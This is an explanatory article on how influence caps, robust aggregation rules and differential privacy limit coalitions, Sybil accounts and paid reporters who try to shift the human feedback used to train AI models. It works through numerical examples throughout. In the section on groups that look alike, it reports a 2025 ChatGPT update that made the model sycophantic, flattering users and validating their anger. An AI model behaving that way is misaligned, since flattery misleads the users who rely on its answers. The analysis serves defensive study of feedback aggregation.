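# How influence caps weaken against coalitions and organized groups

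## Influence caps and the groups that act against them

An influence cap is a rule that limits how much any one person can change a result that many people share. One person, one vote is the most familiar example. In artificial intelligence, the shared result is usually a model. A company sets the model's behaviour partly from the ratings, writing and votes of many people, and that behaviour then affects everyone who uses it. Caps work fairly well against a person acting alone, but less well, sometimes much less well, when people act together or one person runs many accounts. How much protection remains depends on the rule that combines the input.

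### How many people's input shapes one model

Most of the input comes as ratings. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the three steps of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to predict those picks, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The second step assumes one true scoring function behind all the picks and treats disagreement as noise. But people do disagree, so the fitting procedure settles their disputes without anyone having chosen a rule for doing so. Conitzer and colleagues call this a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

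Some raters are hired, and others are ordinary users. For InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained on human ratings in 2022, the researchers wrote the rating instructions and answered hired raters' questions in a shared chat room. They also marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals that train the model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

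People also contribute their own data, such as example answers for the system to imitate or criteria for judging its answers. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI prototype, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts. For every prompt, participants ranked four answers, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, and could write and rate their own criteria.

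The third channel is voting on written rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The result was a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the method. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* extends the idea to any group that wants to shape its own model.

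The public still has little control over the big commercial models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked model answers, and researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. After internal review, the company adopted some of the resulting changes, deferred others and set the rest aside. Anthropic wrote its current 84-page constitution itself. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, and one of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not present it as "flowing from the governed", according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). An influence cap matters less where staff read every proposal before it takes effect, and most where input goes into training in bulk, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do.

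### Why a developer would cap each person

A reporter is anyone whose data, rating, vote or stated preference contributes to a shared result. Reporters have reasons to misreport. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and a training method that simply adds up their reports rewards the strategic ones.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two answers. Answer A is worth 1/2 to each rater. Answer B is worth 3/4 to the first rater and nothing to the second. A method that picks the answer with the highest total picks A, since 1 beats 3/4. Suppose the first rater pretends to dislike a feature of A that she is indifferent to, so that A looks worth 0 to her. The totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, and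 B wins. She gains 1/4 and the other rater loses 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case one such rater among many can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by greatly overstating a preference about something nobody cares about.

One answer is to look for a strategyproof rule, under which no single reporter can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting. But Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, without extra assumptions, any strategyproof RLHF method with m raters can deliver as little as 1/m of the best achievable average satisfaction.

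With a cap, a participant may still gain by lying, but only a tiny amount. The simplest way to cap influence is clipping, which cuts any contribution above a fixed size down to that size before adding it to the rest.

### Ten thousand reporters and an average

Suppose ten thousand people each report a number between −1 and 1 for how a shared assistant should behave, where −1 means "always go along with the user" and 1 means "push back whenever the user seems wrong". The developer sets the assistant to the average.

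Clipping turns any report above 1 into 1 and any report below −1 into −1. Among 10,000 reporters, one person who typed 10,000 would otherwise raise the average by about 1, half the whole scale. After clipping, a person can change their report by at most 2, from one end of the scale to the other, so they can move the average by at most 0.0002. For n reporters, the limit is 2/n.

A coalition is a set of k reporters, out of n, who choose their reports jointly. Its share is k/n. If all k members switch from one end of the scale to the other, the average moves by 2k/n. A coalition of 500 people with a 5% share can therefore move the average by 0.1.

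These figures are ceilings. A coalition of 500 whose members honestly hold the view 0.4, but who all report 1, moves the average by 0.03. The ceiling depends on the coalition's share of reporters, so growth in users protects a model against a group of fixed size but not against one that grows in proportion. If the assistant grows to a million reporters, the same 500 people can move the average by at most 0.001, but a coalition of 5% can still move it by 0.1.

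A limit on each rating does not always limit each person's influence. CoVal confines every rating to the range from −10 to 10. In the fuller of its two versions, a criterion counts for its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and a criterion that a participant wrote in has only one rater, its author. An author who rates her own criterion 10 therefore contributes 10 points before the final rescaling. That equals a criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. Four people who write in the same demand in different words and each rate their own version 10, which is within the allowed range, contribute 40 points between them. Had they all rated one shared criterion 10, they would have contributed about 14. Hitzig and colleagues built the score to compare models with people's preferences, not to withstand an attack, and their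 shorter version merges duplicates.

### What a cap does about lying

Suppose each reporter in the running example wants the average to land near her own ideal, and loses one unit of satisfaction for each unit of distance. Then no lie can gain her more than 0.0002 units of satisfaction. Economists call a rule like this approximately truthful, meaning that misreporting may help, but never by more than a small fixed amount. If people have even a slight reason to be honest, such as conscience or the effort of working out a good lie, most will probably tell the truth.

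This argument has a gap, because the cap limits how far one person can move the average but not how much the assistant's behaviour changes as a result. If the assistant pushes back only when the average is above zero, and the average is 0.0001, one person can flip the behaviour for everyone. Differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data barely changes the probability of any outcome, closes the gap by adding randomness to the result. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar were the first to use it against lying. Pai and Roth (2013) state McSherry and Talwar's observation in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and the guarantee has strength ε (smaller is stronger, and at most 1 here), then no reporter can gain more than 2ε by lying, whatever her preferences. This works without payments, which is an advantage because very few exactly truthful rules exist without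 them.

Kobbi Nissim, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz objected that under an influence cap, telling the truth is nearly the best a reporter can do, but so is saying anything else. She therefore has no reason to lie, but also hardly any reason to think about her report. Pai and Roth and *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) both discuss this objection. Pai and Roth partly fix the problem by making the report bind the person who gives it. In their auction for a digital product, a buyer who overstates what she would pay may have to buy at a price above her true value. A shared assistant has no similar way to bind a reporter, unless her report also sets something that affects only her, such as her personal settings.

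The objection is stronger when groups are involved. Suppose a reporter's honest view is −0.5 and someone pays her to report 1. Her false report moves the average against her by only 0.00015, so any noticeable payment will make up for it. The cap that makes lying pointless for her therefore also makes her report cheap to buy. Someone who buys 500 such reports moves the average by 0.075.

Members who join for their own sake face a similar sum. Each of them enjoys the whole shift, up to 0.1, and not just the 0.0002 that her own report adds. A cap calibrated so that lying is not worth one person's trouble may leave it well worth the trouble of 500. (Any member who quietly went back to reporting honestly would give up at most 0.0002, so holding such a group together is a problem in its own right.)

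Another approach removes the reward for exaggeration altogether. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's future behaviour as a long list of either-or questions. It settles each question by a vote that counts which side a person takes but not how strongly. This is exactly strategyproof in the paper's setting, where a person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers. But the definition of strategyproof compares one person's lie with her honest report while everybody else's reports stay fixed, so it does not cover five hundred reports changing at once.

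### Three kinds of group that look alike

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 reports arrive as exactly 1. At least three different stories fit.

One person may control all 500 accounts, so that one opinion is counted 500 times. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

The accounts may instead belong to 500 real people whom somebody recruited or paid. Each person is entitled to a report, which may or may not match what they think. Payment alone proves little, since OpenAI also paid the InstructGPT raters, who were real people it had instructed and screened for agreement with its researchers. Everyone involved knew that their ratings agreed partly because OpenAI wanted them to.

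A group of 500 people may also simply agree, and such a group can move a model a long way without an organizer. OpenAI's update of April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began rolling it back three days later. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery, and the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made things worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. That account does not involve coordination among users. A limit on each user's clicks would not have helped much, since a great many users shared the same mild preference.

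A cap's effect in each case depends on what it applies to. The table gives the furthest the 500 reports could move the average in the running example under each of three caps. The group cap of 0.01 is arbitrary and used for illustration.

| Who is behind the 500 reports | 0.0002 per account | 0.0002 per person | 0.01 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor with 500 accounts | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
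| 500 recruited or paid people | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01, if the developer can find the link |
| 500 people who sincerely agree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 or 0.1, depending on what counts as a group |

Of the three caps, a developer can enforce only the cap per account by looking at the reports alone. A cap per person requires some way to tell which accounts belong to the same person. A cap per group requires a definition of a group, and any definition that relies on similar reports will also catch the people in the last row, which may be unfair to them. Developers and researchers tend to speak of limiting "each user's" influence, which can mean either a cap per account or a cap per person.

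### From one reporter to k

A limit on one person's influence gives a weaker limit on a group's. For the plain average, the individual limit multiplies by k for a group of k people. Differential privacy behaves similarly for small groups. Pai and Roth show that a coalition of k can gain at most about 2kε, though this bound means little once k approaches 1/ε. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) proves a version for settings where the reporters' views are uncertain, and that guarantee also weakens as the group grows.

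Strategyproofness, which ensures that one person can gain nothing by lying, doesn't weaken gradually in this way as a group grows. Pai and Roth point out that it generally offers no guarantee against collusion, not even a weak one. The looser guarantee, which lets one person gain a little by lying, may therefore protect better against a small coalition.

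## Averages, trimmed averages and medians when reporters coordinate

When reports run from −1 to 1, a coalition of k out of n reporters can change the average by at most 2k/n. If the developer instead clips every report to the range from −C to C, the coalition can change the sum by at most 2Ck and the average by at most 2Ck/n. Lowering C reduces this limit, which helps as long as honest reports are well within the range. Once C is smaller than the size of some honest reports, clipping shrinks those as well as the false ones.

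Clipping limits the size of each member's report but not its direction, and a coalition's influence comes mostly from its members all pushing the same way.

### Honest errors cancel and coordinated pushes add up

If 500 people each shift their report by 1 and toss a coin to choose up or down, the shifts mostly offset each other, and the total shift is typically about 22, the square root of 500. If all 500 shift up, the total is 500, but a clip treats both groups the same because each person's shift is the same size.

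We can use the same arithmetic to find how large a coalition must be to matter. Suppose the 10,000 honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical report is about 0.5 from the average. If people report independently, the random error in the sum grows as √n, and here it is about 0.5 × √10,000 = 50. Dividing by 10,000 gives an error of about 0.005 in the average, the typical distance between the result and the public's true average. If 50 people agree to report 1 higher than they think, they also add 50 to the sum. Half a percent of the reporters can therefore shift the result as much as chance typically does, and somebody who sees only the average can't tell which caused the shift.

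A larger pool helps less than one might expect. With a million reporters the random error in the sum is 500, so it takes 500 coordinated people to match it. That is ten times as many people as before but only a tenth of the share, 0.05%. (The same square root turns up in elections, where it sets how many coordinated voters can swing a close result.)

All of this assumes that honest people err independently, but often they don't. The ChatGPT users whose clicks favoured flattering answers in April 2025 leaned the same way, and errors in the same direction cancel out no better than a coalition's coordinated reports do.

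### Small pushes over thousands of training steps

A developer rarely sets a model's behaviour with one average. Training runs in many small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which that example pushes the model. It averages the gradients and moves the model a short way along the result. Training with differential privacy clips each gradient first and then adds noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, write the clip as

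clip(g, C) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. The formula shortens a long gradient to C and leaves its direction alone, just as clipping did on the line from −1 to 1.

If a coalition supplies a share α of the batch and its gradients all point the same way, it adds at most αC to the average gradient, where C is the clipping limit. A step of size η then moves the model by at most ηαC because of the coalition. Whether these small moves add up depends on how strongly the honest examples oppose them. Suppose one model parameter θ starts at 0, the value that best fits the honest examples, and each honest example pulls it back with force μθ when it moves away. The constant μ measures how strongly the honest data constrain θ. A coalition with 5% of the data pushes θ upward with a constant force of 1, the clipping limit. Each step then adds η(0.05 − 0.95μθ) to θ, and the drift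 stops when the two forces balance, at θ ≈ 0.053/μ.

With μ = 1 the coalition gains 0.053, about what it would gain in a single average. With μ = 0.1 it gains 0.53. With μ = 0 its gain has no limit. At a step size of 0.01, it moves θ by one unit in 2,000 steps without exceeding the clip. Capped training therefore protects a model least on matters that the rest of the data leave undetermined, such as a rare phrase or an obscure topic.

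Solanki and colleagues prove a general version. Without the privacy noise, the model's distance from the group's target after T steps is at most (1 − ηB)^T of its starting value, where B grows in proportion to the group's share. If ηB is 0.001, less than 1% of the distance remains after 5,000 steps. For a group half the size, the bound is about 8%. The theorem assumes the best case for the group, in which members can respond to the model at every step with examples whose gradients point where they want. The noise makes the group's task harder, and in the paper's experiments stronger privacy raised the share the group needed.

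If the developer clips each example's gradient, a person who contributes a thousand examples gets a thousand clipped pushes. In federated learning, many devices or institutions train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes clipping each user's whole update before the server averages them. This restores a cap per account, but k accounts in a round of m users can still move the average by up to 2k/m times the clipping limit.

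### Trimming the ends or taking the middle

Statisticians have worked since the 1960s on rules that discount unusual reports instead of shortening them. A trimmed mean sorts the reports, throws away the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the n − 2f that remain. A median keeps only the middle one. The usual measure of such a rule is its breakdown point, the share of false reports needed to move the result arbitrarily far. Kamath (2024) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that a single report can drag a plain, unclipped average any distance, so its breakdown point is effectively zero. The breakdown point of a trimmed mean is the share it trims from each end, and that of a median is one half.

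A lemma in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) explains why trimming works. If at most f reports are false, a false report higher than every honest one is among the top f, so the rule discards it. The same applies to false reports lower than every honest one, so any false report that survives lies between the lowest and highest honest reports.

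When reports are clipped to a fixed range, no coalition can move the result arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is less informative. A coalition with just over half the reporters can still put the median anywhere in that range, while an average still gives weight to the other reports. For smaller coalitions, it is more useful to compare how far each rule moves, which depends on where the honest reports lie.

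If 500 of the 10,000 reporters all say +1 while the other 9,500 centre on 0, the median moves from the 50th percentile of the honest reports to the 52.6th. This hardly changes the median if honest reports crowd together in the middle, but may shift it noticeably if they are sparse there. The table gives the result for three honest populations, each of which would give 0 on its own.

| Rule | Honest reports uniform from −1 to 1 | Honest reports normal around 0, standard deviation 0.1 | Honest reports split evenly between −1 and 1 |
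|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 0.053 | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| Median | 0.053 | 0.007 | 1 |

The first trimmed mean moves slightly more than the plain average does, even though trimming removes all 500 of the coalition's reports. This is because the rule also cuts the 500 lowest reports, which belong to the honest people who felt most strongly the other way.

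Trimming also requires guessing the coalition's size. If the coalition grows by a fifth, from 500 to 600 people, and the rule still trims 500, then 100 of its reports remain at +1 and the trimmed mean in the middle column doubles from 0.011 to 0.022.

Still, where honest people largely agree, both rules do much better than a fixed clip. A counterexample in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows why. Every honest input is 0, and the coalition reports half the clip. The clip changes no input, and the average shifts in proportion to the coalition's size. In the running example, with a clip of 1 and a 5% coalition, the shift is 0.025. A median or a 5% trimmed mean would stay at exactly 0. Some training methods clip around a moving reference point instead of around zero, but *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) notes that this requires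 a reference point close to the honest average and a matching radius, so the developer must already have a fair idea of the honest answer.

Small pushes can add up over repeated training steps, even under medians and trimmed means. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) studies attackers who keep each push small enough to pass for ordinary randomness in honest gradients. ("Byzantine" describes participants who may send anything at all.) The paper proves that any rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds leaves an error proportional to the attackers' share, even after unlimited training. The error also grows as μ shrinks, as in the example of θ.

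One remedy is momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its own gradients. Averaging reduces random noise but not a consistent bias, so attackers become easier to distinguish. This works only if the attackers are the same participants throughout. If different participants can attack each round, the proof of failure applies to every algorithm, even those that use memory. Momentum also doesn't help when honest participants consistently disagree, because averaging doesn't remove their differences.

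### When a median hurts

The last column of the table shows the median's bad case. Suppose 5,100 people report −1 and 4,900 report +1, so the median is −1. If 101 people, about one percent of the reporters, switch sides, the median moves across the entire scale to +1, while the average moves only from −0.02 to almost exactly 0. An influence cap is meant to keep any one person from changing the result much, but the median fails to do this near a tie, where one person's report can move it by half the scale or more.

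A median can miss the true average even when no one is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues consider an odd number of reports that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many reports come in. Lopsided opinion causes a smaller error. In another of their examples, the average is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and more data doesn't close the gap. They also trained a model to recognize handwritten digits when half the examples came from one class, a quarter from a second, and so on. With median-like rules, the model learned the two most common classes and ignored the other eight.

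Malkani (2026) found similar effects with hospital data in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, which tested eight ways of combining model updates on three medical datasets, each from four to six institutions. The robust rules often helped against a single attacker. On breast-cancer data, the plain average lost 8.8 points, while the robust rules lost between 1.5 and 2.9. But on skin-lesion images with no attacker, replacing the plain average with a median cut accuracy from 49.6% to 44.3%. The median gave the largest clinic, whose updates lay furthest from the rest, about half of an equal share of influence.

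A subtler attack did more harm to the median than to the average. In the heart-disease data, one hospital shifted its update by one standard deviation of the honest hospitals' updates. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median and almost nothing under the average. These results come from a single-author preprint that used tiny federations and simple models, so the exact numbers won't carry over to ten thousand reporters. The mechanism probably will, since a report within the normal range can shift the middle of a ranking without looking unusual.

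Weighting the median by data makes things worse. One of six clinics held 53.4% of the skin images, so the weighted median returned that clinic's update each time, and the other five had virtually no influence.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to keep the plain average. It studies participants who mislabel their data but otherwise follow the rules, which limits the harm each can do. The average's error then scales with the bad participants' share times how far one of them can stray from the honest average. A robust rule's error scales with the same share times how far honest participants stray from that average, sometimes with a larger multiple. A robust rule therefore gains nothing when honest participants stray as far as attackers can. The experiments, with ten participants and one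 of them poisoned, support this. The plain average did best when each participant held images of a single class, but it did visibly worse than the robust rules when all held similar data and the model was simple.

A closed scale limits how far any reporter can move an average, because nobody can lie by more than the length of the scale. A median is a good choice when honest reports bunch around one centre and the coalition stands far outside it. With a median, a group also can't gain by lying if each member only wants the result near her own ideal. An average is safer when honest opinion is split into two camps or includes a minority whose view ought to count. Developers seldom know in advance which case applies, and it may differ between questions.

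### The limit that no rule can beat

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive, 500 at +1, 500 at −1 and 9,000 at 0. If the 500 at +1 are a coalition, the honest average is −500/9,500, or −0.053. If the 500 at −1 are the coalition instead, the honest average is +0.053. The reports are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer. The two honest averages are 0.105 apart, so that answer is wrong by at least 0.053 in one of the cases. For a coalition of k among n reporters, the unavoidable error is k/(n − k), roughly the coalition's share. Collecting more reports in the same proportions, even a million, doesn't reduce the error.

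On this scale the plain clipped average never errs by more than 2k/n, or 0.1 for a 5% coalition, so no other rule can halve its worst case. The median's worst case is far larger, as in the split population. The median does better in favourable conditions, where its error is close to the smallest possible. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves that for normally distributed honest data, no algorithm can reliably estimate the average to within about 1.25 standard deviations times the coalition's share. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a 5% coalition, that limit is 0.0063, and the median moved by 0.0066.

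The unavoidable error is larger when less can be assumed about honest reporters. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that when only the standard deviation of the honest reports is known, this error is on the order of that deviation times the square root of the share of reporters who coordinate. For a 5% share, the square root is 0.22, more than four times the share itself.

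Models add a difficulty because they have millions of parameters rather than one. Taking the median of each parameter separately leaves a small error in every one, and over d parameters the errors can add up to about √d times as much. Rules that avoided this took far too long to compute until two groups solved the problem in 2016. Kamath describes the principle behind the solution. Members of a coalition may each look ordinary, but if they shift the average noticeably, the reports as a whole vary unusually widely in some direction. An algorithm can search for that direction and discard the reports responsible. A sincere minority whose members agree with each other would produce much the same pattern.

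*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) speeds up such a rule so that its running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data, and reports that it held up with 20% of the inputs corrupted. Older rules can fail abruptly. In tests in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), one generalization of the median kept accuracy above 90% against five kinds of attack but fell to 9% against a sixth. The paper's new rule never dropped below 92%, but it was tested against only those six attacks.

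Disagreement among honest reporters limits even better algorithms. A standard measure, κ, is the guaranteed upper limit on the ratio of a rule's squared error to the honest reports' average squared distance from their own mean. For the trimmed mean, *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives κ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)), where f of the n reports are false. When 5% are false, κ is 0.35, which guarantees an error below about 0.6 standard deviations of the honest reports. The trimmed means in the table moved by about 0.1 or less, so the guarantee is loose.

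In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) put the best achievable κ on the order of f/n. They also cite an earlier result that differences among honest participants lower the breakdown point from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast honest gradients spread apart as the model moves away from its optimum. At B = 1, a third of the participants is too many. They themselves show, for regression models, that B shrinks as each participant supplies more fresh data, so a developer can recover much of the lost tolerance with larger samples. The remaining error includes κ times the amount by which honest participants truly differ, which more data from each participant does not reduce.

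## How differential privacy's guarantee weakens with group size

Medians and trimmed means limit a coalition by ranking or discarding reports. With differential privacy, the developer keeps every report, clips each one to limit its size, and adds random noise to the result. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 to protect confidential data, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it. The noise also limits how much one person can influence the result, and the limit for a group can be calculated from the limit for one person with simple arithmetic.

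### A privacy promise is also an influence cap

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of outcomes E,

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most 1.105 times its original value, plus δ, a small allowance that is often a millionth or less.

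The inequality protects privacy because somebody who sees the result can barely tell what Alice reported. It also means that Alice can barely change the probability of any result by reporting something else. This follows directly because the inequality holds for any set of outcomes, including every result she might want.

The limit also covers whatever the developer later does with the result, such as checking whether it is above zero. In the earlier example, the assistant pushes back only if the average is positive. When the average is 0.0001, one of the 10,000 people can make it negative by switching from 1 to −1.

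Now suppose the developer adds Laplace noise, which is centred on zero and whose probability density falls by a factor of e for each "scale" of distance from zero. For a guarantee of ε, the scale must be the most one person can move the average, divided by ε, which here is 0.0002/0.1 = 0.002. With this noise, the assistant pushes back with probability 52.4% before the person switches and 47.6% afterwards.

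### Changing one person at a time

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record. To compare datasets that differ in k records, we can change the records one at a time. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome with the original data, P₁ its probability after one change, and so on up to P_k. The first two steps give

P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε P₂ + δ.

Substituting the second into the first gives P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) P₂ + δ(1 + e^ε). After k steps,

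P₀ ≤ e^(kε) P_k + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The sum in brackets is a geometric series equal to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). When k people's data change at once, ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). This weaker guarantee is called group privacy, and Xie and colleagues use the same formula for groups of attackers in federated learning.

The probability ratio, e^(kε), grows exponentially with k, although the parameter kε grows only linearly. The table uses ε = 0.1. Its last column shows the chance that the assistant, whose Laplace noise has δ = 0, still pushes back after k people have switched from 1 to −1.

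| People who switch | Largest ratio, e^(kε) | Added term if δ = 10^−6 | Chance the assistant pushes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.000001 | 48% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.000016 | 19% |
| 50 | 148 | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 0.21 | 0.002% |

Fifty people, half a percent of the reporters, almost settle a question that would otherwise have been close to 50-50. With δ = 10^−6, the added term exceeds 1 once the group reaches 116 people. Because no probability can exceed 1, the formula no longer limits anything.

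The group formula doesn't depend on n, the number of reporters, so at ε = 0.1 the ratio for fifty people is 148 whether there are ten thousand reporters or ten million. But a developer with more reporters can choose a smaller ε without losing accuracy, because each person moves the average less. If the noise stays at 0.002 and the pool grows to a million, ε falls to 0.001, and fifty people can then change any probability by only about 5%. If the developer instead keeps ε at 0.1 and uses the larger pool to reduce the noise, protection against those fifty doesn't improve.

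### When the group bound is tight

In the example, the actual probabilities come very close to the bound. After fifty people switch, the chance of pushing back falls from 52.4% to 0.35%, a factor of 148. This happens because every member pushes the same way and the noise is shaped so that each further push lowers the probability by a factor of e^ε. A group whose members push in different directions moves the result less, so the bound overstates their influence.

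The bound is also loose for outcomes that are already fairly likely. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 5% and 30 people change their reports. Since e^3 is about 20, the ratio alone would allow the outcome to become certain. But the definition also applies to the outcome not happening, and that probability can shrink from 95% by at most a factor of 20, to just under 5%. The outcome's probability can therefore rise to at most about 95%.

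Applying both limits at every step, not only at the end, gives a tighter bound. The first person can raise 5% to at most 5.5%, the second can raise that to 6.1%, and so on. Once the probability is near one half, the limit on the probability that the outcome doesn't happen becomes the stricter one, and growth slows. After 30 steps the outcome has a probability of at most 75%. Dong and colleagues prove that this step-by-step bound cannot in general be improved. They also show that no single pair of ε and δ can describe it exactly, so a developer who publishes only kε and δ somewhat overstates a group's power.

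### The Gaussian form

Many systems, including most private training of AI models, use normally distributed (Gaussian) noise. For these, Dong and colleagues replace ε and δ with one number, μ. A procedure satisfies the guarantee for a given μ if detecting a change to one person's record is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is centred at 0 or at μ. The developer achieves this by setting the standard deviation of the noise to the most one person can move the result, divided by μ. In the running example, μ = 0.1 again requires noise of 0.002.

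For a group of k people, μ becomes kμ. An outcome with probability p can rise to at most

Φ(Φ^−1(p) + kμ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. With μ = 0.1, one person can raise a 5% outcome to about 6%, ten people can raise it to 26%, and thirty to 91%. Dong and colleagues regard μ up to 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline, and 6 or more as promising almost nothing. If each person has μ = 0.1, five people together are within the reasonable range, ten are borderline, and there is almost no protection against sixty.

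The choice of formula makes a large difference. Noise with μ = 0.1 also satisfies ordinary differential privacy with ε of about 0.4 and δ of about 10^−6. Putting those two numbers into the group formula for ten people gives a limit of 98% for the 5% outcome, but the Gaussian form shows that the true limit is 26%. A calculation that makes a system look defenceless against ten people may therefore overstate the risk.

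The guarantee also weakens faster with group size than with repetition. If a developer updates the assistant T times with fresh Gaussian noise, μ for one person who reports every time grows to √T × μ, since the noise partly averages out over the rounds. One person reporting for a hundred rounds has the same μ as ten people in a single round. For a coalition of k people who report in every round, μ grows to k√T × μ, so ten people over a hundred rounds have the same μ as a hundred people in a single round.

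### What a coalition can gain by lying

*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) describes differentially private rules as "automatically resilient to coalitions". They do resist coalitions, but their protection weakens as the coalition grows, at a rate we can calculate.

Suppose each person's satisfaction with the outcome runs from 0 to 1. Let U be a member's expected satisfaction if the whole coalition reports honestly, and U′ her expected satisfaction if all k members lie. With δ = 0, group privacy limits averages in the same way as probabilities, so U ≥ e^(−kε) U′. Her gain from the joint lie is therefore

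U′ − U ≤ (1 − e^(−kε)) U′ ≤ 1 − e^(−kε).

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.10 for one person, 0.63 for ten and 0.99 for fifty. Nobody can gain more than 1, so the limit for fifty people rules out almost nothing. Pai and Roth's simpler approximation, 2kε, reaches 1 at five people. Applying the same inequality to dissatisfaction (1 minus satisfaction) gives a somewhat tighter limit, (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1), which is 0.05 for one person, 0.46 for ten and 0.99 for fifty.

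These are upper limits, and the actual gain depends on how a reporter's satisfaction varies with the outcome. If she cares only whether the assistant pushes back, and the average is near zero, ten people can gain up to 0.39 each. If her satisfaction changes smoothly with the average, the same ten people shift the average by only 0.002 and gain almost nothing. Coalitions therefore have the most to gain where a small change in the result causes a large change in behaviour.

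The scale from 0 to 1 also does not show how much is at stake. For a company whose best outcome is worth $10 million more than its worst, the tighter limit at ε = 0.1 still allows a gain of up to $500,000 from one false report and $4.6 million from ten. An ordinary user with little at stake has almost no reason to lie under the same rule. Approximate truthfulness therefore gives less protection against campaigns, because whoever pays for a campaign usually has more at stake than a typical reporter.

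Some mechanisms remove even the small individual gain from misreporting. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) gives one for settings in which each person's satisfaction depends only on the outcome and her own information. The mechanism is strategyproof and falls short of the best result by an amount on the order of 1/√n.

One way to build such a mechanism is to switch at random, some of the time, to a second procedure that penalizes anyone who makes a false report. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and ε is 0.01. By the tighter limit, one person can gain at most about 0.005 by lying, so using the second procedure 2.5% of the time is enough to deter her. Each member of a coalition of ten can gain up to 0.05, and deterring them would take the second procedure about 20% of the time. For a coalition of fifty it would take 55%,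 so the second procedure would decide most questions.

### Noise for a whole group

A developer can choose the noise to protect against a group from the start. In the running example, k people can move the average by 2k/n, so the Laplace noise needs a scale of 2k/(nε) to guarantee ε for the whole group. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.002 for one person, 0.02 for ten, and 1 for 500.

Noise with a scale of 1 produces a typical error of 1, which is large enough to obscure an average that can only lie between −1 and 1. If the true average is 0.3, a clear preference for pushing back, the noisy result has the wrong sign 37% of the time.

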